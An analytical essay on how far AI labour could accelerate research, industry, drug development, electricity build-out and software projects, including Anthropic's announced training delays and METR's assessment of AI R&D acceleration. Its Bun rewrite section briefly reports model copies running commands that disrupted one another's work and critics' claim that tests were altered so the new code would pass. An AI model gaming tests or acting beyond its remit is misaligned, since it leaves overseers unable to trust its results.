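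Experiments also need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million machine researchers would have to share the computing available for experiments, and they would also need chips to run on.

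The most direct attempt to measure how well thinking can replace computing produced two contradictory answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in this period. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by using much more computing per employee. The equation is

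ln(*K* ÷ *H*) = *σ* × ln(*w* ÷ *c*) + constant

*K* is research computing, *H* the number of employees, *w* their wage and *c* the price of computing. The estimate for the elasticity *σ* was 2.58, so a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. With an elasticity this high, a shortage of computing wouldn't stop machine researchers from accelerating progress.

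Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Computing had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that experiments scaled to them had become more expensive. The estimate for *σ* fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

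Both estimates are fragile because they rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The figure for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of computing, and fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they used a different method.

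An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line for an acceleration that relies on software alone. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and machines do all the research:

- If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by thinking's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of 0.7, *r* would have to exceed about 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, and with that as the weight, *r* would have to exceed 3.
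- If it is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually stops the acceleration, unless human researchers alone could have kept it going, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

If the elasticity is a little below 1, a computing bottleneck could prevent runaway progress but still allow several very fast years. At 0.8, with equal weights, research effort could rise 16-fold before it reached its limit.

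Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, according to Chan and colleagues. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found training methods improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so small experiments could miss some of the most useful improvements. However, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were looking for such methods, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different ones.

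Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a different argument, that AI research is too messy for automated trial and error. Its author helped to train the model Tülu 3 and found that a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved its mathematics. People who expect rapid acceleration reply that forecasts of very large speed-ups already assume machines that are better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts. This reply addresses the messiness well, though such machines might take much longer to build. It doesn't address the limits on computing, because even a brilliant researcher needs chips to run experiments.

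Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to give teams extra AI labour instead of extra people. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

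## Building the new technology and getting it used

In the battery example, five of the eight years of serial time come after engineers have a working design. Construction takes two years and adoption takes three. Better experiments don't shorten either, so a forecaster needs separate reasons to expect companies to build factories faster and people to buy the product sooner.

### Robots that build robots

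The industrial doubling time is how long factories, machines and energy supply take to produce another stock of equal size. It is now decades, mainly because there aren't enough workers for more factories. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

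Robots that could do all physical work would remove this limit, because factories could then make workers too. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost about $30,000, since it uses much the same parts as a car. If it ran every hour of the year and did the work of someone paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Wages would probably fall as robots became common, so later robots would take longer to pay for themselves. Such quick returns would make investors want to build robots, but how fast they could build them depends on the supply of steel, chips, electricity and other factory inputs.

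In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Eventually, machines the size of molecules copy themselves in days or weeks.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar range. They think output could double every few years or months at current rates of manufacturing, and perhaps every few days or weeks later on, though they don't claim to know the peak rate. They describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, and they expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable ones.

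### Where the one-year figure comes from

Binder also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, using tables in which the American government records what some 400 industries buy from one another. A longer post, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the mathematics. It looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest if nobody consumes anything:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *g* × *Bx*

Here *x* is the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is the part industries use up as materials and energy, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *g* × *Bx* is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate *g*.

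Suppose, for simplicity, that an economy makes a single product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 35 cents of materials and energy and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and producing it takes a dollar's worth of buildings and machines. Spending the remaining 60 cents on more buildings and machines adds capacity for another 60 cents of yearly output, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

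With the real data, the doubling times in months are:

| What the calculation includes | Present working hours | Emergency staffing | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus more expensive mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

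The construction row is based on an assumed average of six months between spending money on a building and using the building. Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay were two years, the economy would still double in less than two years. Consumption matters more than construction time, because whatever people consume can't go into new factories.

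In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time at present working hours would rise from 15 months to 25 if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing power. That is less favourable than the table suggests, but Binder writes in his essay that a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference.

Energy makes a bigger difference. The table allows for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the cost of mining. But if everything runs on solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs, the calculated doubling time at emergency staffing rises from 11 months to 18, excluding construction delays and consumption. Adding those in the same proportions as in the table would bring it to more than three years.

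All these rates apply to an economy that is already largely heavy industry. Machinery would make up about 17% of its output, compared with 1% of American output today. Binder also simulated the transition from the present economy, assuming that AI could already do all human work. Overall production took several years to double. Electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two. A battery factory started soon after capable robots appear would be built during this slow phase, so a one-year doubling time is a poor guide to how long it would take to build.

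### Organisms, materials and missing parts

The idea that industry could double in days or weeks comes from living things. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) accepts that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. A fruit fly gets its complex nutrients ready-made from other organisms. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a fairer comparison because it can double in a few days using only sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. But duckweed doesn't smelt steel or make computer chips, and its existence doesn't show how long engineers would need to design a machine that grows like it.

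Epoch AI therefore wants researchers to choose a specific technology, state what the AI workers can do, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. The only public example it knows of is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he finds could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant. If that is right, the 18-month doubling time for an economy running on today's solar panels and batteries is largely a result of current designs.

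Raw materials look like a weaker limit. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts carries 100 times as much energy as people use now. Solar panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so they would have to cover several times that area to supply that much. That leaves plenty of room for growth, although energy use would reach 100 times today's level in fewer than seven doublings.

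National totals are less useful for judging supply chains. They measure machines in dollars, but an extra billion dollars' worth of ordinary machine tools can't replace one missing specialised machine. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialised suppliers. Missing workers may be easier to replace than missing machines. Binder argues that if machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, the people freed from those tasks could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before it needed more workers. This assumes that the people who moved, such as former lorry drivers, could learn the remaining task.

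### Power, memory and construction in 2026

Companies that build AI data centres have money and eager customers, but they have to wait for equipment. In October 2025 SK Hynix, one of the three large makers of computer memory, said it had already sold everything it would produce in 2026. Its rival Micron began work on a new factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected the first chips in 2027. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, entered 2026 with orders and reservations stretching into 2029. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

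A single data centre can open quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis after 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. A whole industry can't do the same, because there are only so many empty factories and mobile turbines. American electricity generation has lately grown by roughly 2% a year. At that pace it would take 35 years to double, compared with about four in Binder's simulation.

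Some of the delay comes from manufacturers' caution. Turbine makers built too much capacity around 2000 and lost money when orders collapsed, and memory makers went through a severe slump in 2023. Both hesitate to build factories that may stand idle in five years. Machine labour could draw up the plans for a new factory in days, but the owners might still wait to see whether demand lasts.

### Invention, application and use

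In arguing that the transition will be slow, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. AI laboratories can improve their models every few months, but developers then need longer to make a reliable product, and hospitals, banks or schools need longer still to change how they work.

Safety is a large part of why adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health-records company Epic sold to American hospitals. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital. After failures like this, doctors and regulators want evidence from real patients, which takes time to collect. The other part is that organisations have to change how they work, just as factories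 had to rearrange their machines around electric motors.

In a later note, Narayanan adds that handing a task to AI doesn't automate the process it belongs to, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He points to software companies that still need engineers even though AI writes nearly all their code.

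His argument holds only while machines are worse than people at this in-between work. Narayanan himself gives little weight to AI's present weaknesses in creativity and judgement, because developers may soon overcome them. The case from safety and organisational change is stronger, because people have no reason to trust even a perfect model until they have evidence that it works.

### What the adoption figures show

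The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any of their functions. In November 2025, about 18% said they had, and in July 2026, about 22% did. If adoption follows a logistic curve, half of American businesses will use AI by late 2029 and 90% by 2035. Going from 10% to 90% would take just under 12 years, about as long as cars took to replace horses.

The 12-year estimate is rough, because rounding in the two percentages alone could move it to anywhere between nine and 16 years. The survey also counts a business as using AI if one person there has asked a chatbot to draft a letter, so reorganising whole companies around AI would probably take longer.

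Individuals have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, a doubling about every eight months. Anybody with a phone can start using it in a minute, for free and without approval from a lawyer or a manager.

Companies that use AI often see little effect on their profits. In the survey for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business and 23% said they were scaling up AI agents, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026) similarly notes that AI was solving open problems in mathematics while most people went to work and collected their pay much as before.

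Faster, Please! offers one explanation, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend money on data systems, retraining and new ways of working, which can lower their measured output before the benefits arrive. If this is right, the share of companies reporting an effect on profits should start to rise within a few years. If that share stays flat while the use of agents keeps growing, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look stronger.

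### Fast adoption once a technology pays

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks that a technology usually spreads slowly until it saves more than it costs. When it reaches that threshold in a particular use, firms adopt it quickly, their productivity jumps, and the change is soon over. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and cites research on electrification as evidence.

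*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) examines American manufacturing between 1890 and 1940. Sending electricity over long distances was at first impossible or too expensive, so factories near large hydroelectric plants got cheap power before others did. Industries that already used a lot of power had the most to gain. The paper measures the productivity gap between these industries and those that used less power in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant, and compares it with the same gap in counties further away. This removes any advantage shared by all industries in a county, or that an industry had in every county.

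The gains came quickly where power was cheap. By 1920, counties near a power plant had seen productivity in industries that used a lot of power grow about 10% more, relative to industries that used little, than other counties had. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, factories near the plants had also invested in more equipment and changed their mix of jobs. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the long delays that earlier historians had described.

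Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* used records of individual North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. Comparing firms can mislead if better-run firms electrify first, so the evidence from geography is a useful check.

These results support Smith and weaken the claim that factory owners needed decades to learn how to use electric motors. The national transition was still slow. According to Damron, electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing reached 80% only by 1930. Because cheap power reached different places at different times, much of the apparent delay in adoption was due to slow construction.

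A national transition can be slow even when each industry adopts the technology quickly. Suppose a technology becomes worthwhile in one more industry each year, and each industry then adopts it fully within a year. With 30 industries, the transition takes 30 years, although no industry takes more than one. If machine labour made costs fall five times as fast, the whole transition would take about seven years. On the threshold account, a large speed-up is therefore possible wherever better engineering can bring costs down. It is less likely where a product is already worth adopting and regulators are waiting for safety data.

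### New firms and rival states

New firms could avoid much of the trouble of reorganising, because a company that uses machine labour from the start has no staff to retrain and no old systems to replace. Its competitors must then change or lose customers. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like skilled employees joining a company than like cars or railways. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when such workers will exist. That is fair for estimating the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years matter for the speed-up factor, because three years of adoption are a third of the battery's nine-year transition.

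The software industry has provided an early test. According to Narayanan, AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but companies haven't dropped their software suppliers and built their own programs, as many people expected they would. New firms would find it harder still to replace a hospital or an electricity company, since they would need licences, buildings and the public's trust.

Pressure from other countries could be stronger. Binder calculates that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times its rival's production. He argues that a ban on robots in one American state would move the factories to the next, and that a ban in one country would give other countries the advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries could grow faster than democracies by saving more and ignoring environmental rules. Forethought's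 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's economic output could be equivalent to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

Countries don't always follow a rival that adopts a useful technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although neighbouring France kept running dozens of reactors. France's advantage was too small to change German policy, but a fourfold lead in production would be very hard to ignore. The pressure to keep up with rivals would therefore be weakest at the beginning, when the first robot factories are a tiny part of the economy. It would also speed up some uses more than others, because an army can buy a million drones without any school or hospital changing how it works.

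### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies can also hold a technology back deliberately. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that the first policies on AI were at least a year behind its progress. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants AI regulated like cars, aircraft and drugs. Companies would have to rigorously test their most advanced models, and the government could block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Rules like these add a wait before each release, and passing them is also slow.

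Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, along with a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new advanced model to help build successors. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days and wants Congress to impose it on every leading AI developer.

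How fast AI can improve AI depends heavily on the length of the wait. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency at first takes 4.5 months to double. Suppose each new model brings one doubling and then helps to build the next model. If all other work took no time, a 14-day wait would limit progress to almost ten times today's pace, a 60-day wait to 2.3 times, and a 90-day wait to 1.5 times. The real limits would be looser, because older models could keep working during the wait and a new model might bring more than one doubling. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do little to slow AI research until it was already much faster than it is now, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could still slow it noticeably at today's pace.

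*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Anthropic set the original date, will decide when the safety work is good enough, and decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But the post also gives a reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

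The delay hurts Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". In the Russian news report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, from Profile, he says the leading American companies are only a few months apart and lead Chinese competitors by 6 to 12 months at best. Six weeks is a large part of such a lead, though Anthropic's smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time. A company acting alone can't give up much more than this without falling behind, and the industry as a whole would hardly slow down if it did.

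A general slowdown in AI could give people significantly more time to build and regulate things. In Noahpinion, Smith estimates that halving the pace of AI progress would delay an intelligence explosion by two to five years, from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He doubts this would achieve much, but Micron's memory factory needs about four years from groundbreaking to its first chips, and policy that lags AI by a year could catch up in two.

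## Three worked estimates

The battery example used invented durations. Published ones exist for many transitions, but they rarely show how much of a stage is thinking or coordination, so a forecaster still has to guess that part. The three estimates below use the same illustrative assumptions:

- **Low:** machine labour makes thinking and coordination twice as fast, and everything else takes as long as before.
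- **Middle:** thinking and coordination become ten times as fast, and everything else takes three-quarters as long because better planning removes some tests and waits.
- **High:** thinking and coordination become a hundred times as fast, and everything else takes half as long.

For each stage,

time left = thinking and coordination ÷ speed + other time × share that remains

### A new drug

Finding a drug for a biological target and testing it in animals takes about four to seven years, according to the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers, as cited by the software company IntuitionLabs. This is a weak source, so the midpoint of 5.5 years is approximate.

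The time in human trials is much better documented. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) examined 405 drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2020, and found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it in many more patients. A 2021 report from the trade group BIO gives averages of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three phases and 1.3 years for regulatory review. These add up to 10.5 years, so the table scales them down to match the 8.3-year median.

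| Stage | Usual years | Thinking and coordination (guess) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Phase I | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Phase II | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Phase III | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Review | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Whole transition | 13.8 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Speed-up factor | | | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

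The total of 13.8 years looks about right. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the most innovative cancer drugs took 14.3 years from patent to availability in Britain's National Health Service, though that period starts and ends later than the one estimated here.

The result depends most on how far the waiting can shrink. Making thinking ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.8 times if the waits stay the same and 3.3 times if they halve. Under the high assumptions, an ordinary drug would get through trials and review in 2.3 years, compared with 2.7 years (984 days) for the lung-cancer drug osimertinib, the fastest of the 405 drugs. COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021), but only to reach emergency authorisation.

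Regulators can shorten the waits by accepting different evidence. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, spent about three years less in development. Priority review, which only speeds up the regulator's reading, cut the review by about 103 days. Some of the three-year difference may come from the kinds of drugs that qualify, but the contrast suggests that faster review alone won't save much time.

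Faster discovery alone would help less than many people expect. Under the middle assumptions, it would make the whole transition 1.3 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, trials and review would still take 8.3 years, so the transition would be only 1.7 times as fast.

Better discovery could also produce drugs that fail less often. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023 as 47.3% in phase I, 28% in phase II, 55% in phase III and 91.8% at review. Together, these rates give a candidate entering phase I a 6.7% chance of approval, or about 15 candidates per approval. If machines chose targets so well that the phase II rate doubled, that number would fall to about 7.5.

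Successful drugs would not get through trials any faster, but fewer drugs would fail. If failed trials take as long as successful ones, the total time spent on trials and reviews for each approved drug would fall from 54 years to 30. For a disease where researchers test one candidate at a time, patients would wait 24 years less for a treatment. Where 15 companies test their candidates at the same time, most of the saving would be money. Companies also drop many drugs because they expect poor sales, and a better understanding of biology won't change that.

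### A country's electricity supply

American power plants have to apply for a grid connection. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that the typical plant took 22 months from application to operation in 2008, 36 in 2015 and 55 in 2024. For plants finished in 2025, Berkeley Lab puts the median at over five years. Much of the increase probably comes from studies, negotiation and queueing, since building a solar farm hasn't become two or three times slower.

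Getting a signed connection agreement takes well over three of those years, according to the American Public Power Association. Permits can take as long, but developers often seek them at the same time. The median full federal environmental review took 3.5 years between 2010 and 2018, according to the government's Council on Environmental Quality. About two years remain after the agreement. A solar farm takes roughly a year to build, and the other year in the table is for waiting for equipment. That wait can be much longer. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that large transformers could take up to four years to arrive.

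Replacing most of a country's generation means doing this hundreds of times, with many projects under way at once. In France, where the transition was fast, nuclear power rose from about a quarter of electricity in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990, or five percentage points a year. At that pace, replacing 80% of a country's generation takes 16 years once the first plants are running.

| Stage | Usual years | Thinking and coordination (guess) | Low | Middle | High |
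|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid agreement, first plants | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Remaining wait for equipment | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Construction of the first plants | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Building the rest | 16.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Whole transition | 21.5 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Speed-up factor | | | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The estimate depends most on how long the physical work in "building the rest" takes. If it takes the full 12 years, the middle speed-up falls to 1.5, and if it takes six, the speed-up rises to 2.6. Electricity generation doubles in about four years in Binder's simulation, which is faster than even the high assumptions here, but the simulation assumes robots that can do the construction.

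If permits and grid procedures stay as they are, the first plants still wait 3.5 years, however quickly and well machines prepare the applications. The four years of coordination in building the rest also remain if they are approvals for later plants and power lines. With both delays unchanged, the middle estimate rises from 11.3 years to 17.7, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. The high assumptions give 14 years, a speed-up of 1.5 times.

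People may shorten these waits without machine labour. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that connection times improved in the first half of 2026. If reforms would have saved a year anyway, the human baseline should be a year shorter.

### A large software system

Software should be the most favourable of the three cases, since almost all the work happens on computers, and the estimate can be checked against a recent example. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes how AI moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that Bun kept having. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version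 of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then he had up to 64 copies work on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the new code and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. The copies soon began running commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid those commands. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days. None of it worked at first, and the copies spent about 12 hours fixing errors that kept it from compiling (Sumner counted about 16,000). Most of the remaining time was spent getting Bun's tests to pass on six kinds of computer.

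Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The split of that year into stages is also a guess. The three months for release are roughly how long Bun's release took.

| Stage | Usual months | Thinking and coordination (guess) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
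| Fixing errors until the tests pass | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Trial use and release | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Whole transition | 15.0 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Speed-up factor | | | 1.8 | 5.6 | 15 |

The speed of the machines matters most here. The middle speed-up would be 1.9 if they were only twice as fast as people, and 10 if they were a hundred times as fast.

Bun's first three stages took 11 days, close to the high estimate of about ten, and 33 times faster than a year. But the announcement of the first stable release, *Bun 1.4*, came 14 weeks later, on 20 August. If the human team had also needed those 14 weeks, the speed-up for the whole transition would be about four. Some of that time went into new features unrelated to the rewrite. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been using the new version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found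 evidence of this in his own copy. If the transition is counted as complete on 17 June, the speed-up is about nine.

A fair comparison would give a human team the same knowledge of the code, the same tests and the same instruction to translate it as literally as possible. Both teams would stop at the same level of quality, and the time counted would include repairs made after the code was merged. Thirty engineers could divide up the files and might finish in a few months, so "33 times faster" means 33 times faster than a team of three. Sumner's computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, probably less than employing one engineer in San Francisco for a year.

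Nobody ran such a comparison, and Sumner's employer benefits if the human estimate is high. Still, his guess doesn't look inflated. It implies that each engineer would translate and debug about 700 lines per working day. Volunteers took about two years to move the fish shell, a program roughly a tenth as long, from C++ to Rust, though they worked in their spare time. Sumner also says his team would never have done the rewrite by hand. A speed-up factor doesn't measure this effect, because it requires a human project for comparison.

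The quality of the result is harder to judge. Sumner reports 19 new bugs, all since fixed, and says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say some tests were changed so that the new version would pass, which would be compatible with his statement. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, blames Bun's problems on poor code quality. If he is right, some of the improvement may come from cleaning up bad code rather than from changing languages.

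Bun was unusually well suited to machine labour because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks could detect many mistakes without a person reading the code. A team designing a new hospital records system has no such program to match and no such test suite.

### Common mistakes

One mistake is to multiply speed-ups that apply to different stages. If drug discovery became ten times as fast and trials twice as fast, discovery would take 0.55 years, trials 3.65 and review still one. The total would be 5.2 years, which makes the whole transition 2.7 times as fast, not 20. Multiplying works only when both gains apply to the same work, as when a laboratory needs half as many tests and runs each one twice as fast.

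Forecasters can also count overlapping stages twice. The three years to a grid agreement and the five years to operation both start with the same application, so adding them gives eight years for a process that takes five. Overlap also affects how much time a faster stage saves. If permits take 3.5 years and the grid agreement takes three years in parallel, an instant grid agreement saves no time.

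The third mistake is to ignore abandoned projects. Only 13% of the American generating capacity that developers applied to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%. At that rate, a country that wants 100 gigawatts of new plants needs applications for about 770. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing an agreement. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, counts over 1,800 gigawatts of withdrawals among projects that joined the queue in 2020 or later.

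The times recorded for finished plants and approved drugs leave out failed projects, so they understate the work behind each success. Machine labour could reduce the work wasted on failures by spotting bad projects before developers apply. It could also make applications so easy to prepare that developers submit far more of them, which would lengthen the queue.

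## Whether AI research has already sped up

The Bun rewrite was a single project, and the person who ran it supplied the human baseline. AI companies run many projects at once and do most of their work on computers, so a general speed-up from machine labour should show up there early. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

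From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees, and the company showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on agents. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, such as those that a program or another model can grade, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

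The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. When Anthropic released its model Haiku 5.5, it put the acceleration at a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

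The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

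So far, AI has sped up AI research mainly by assisting people. CNA reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or because METR gives too little weight to causes other than AI. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident about this.

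### What Anthropic kept back

METR submitted about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

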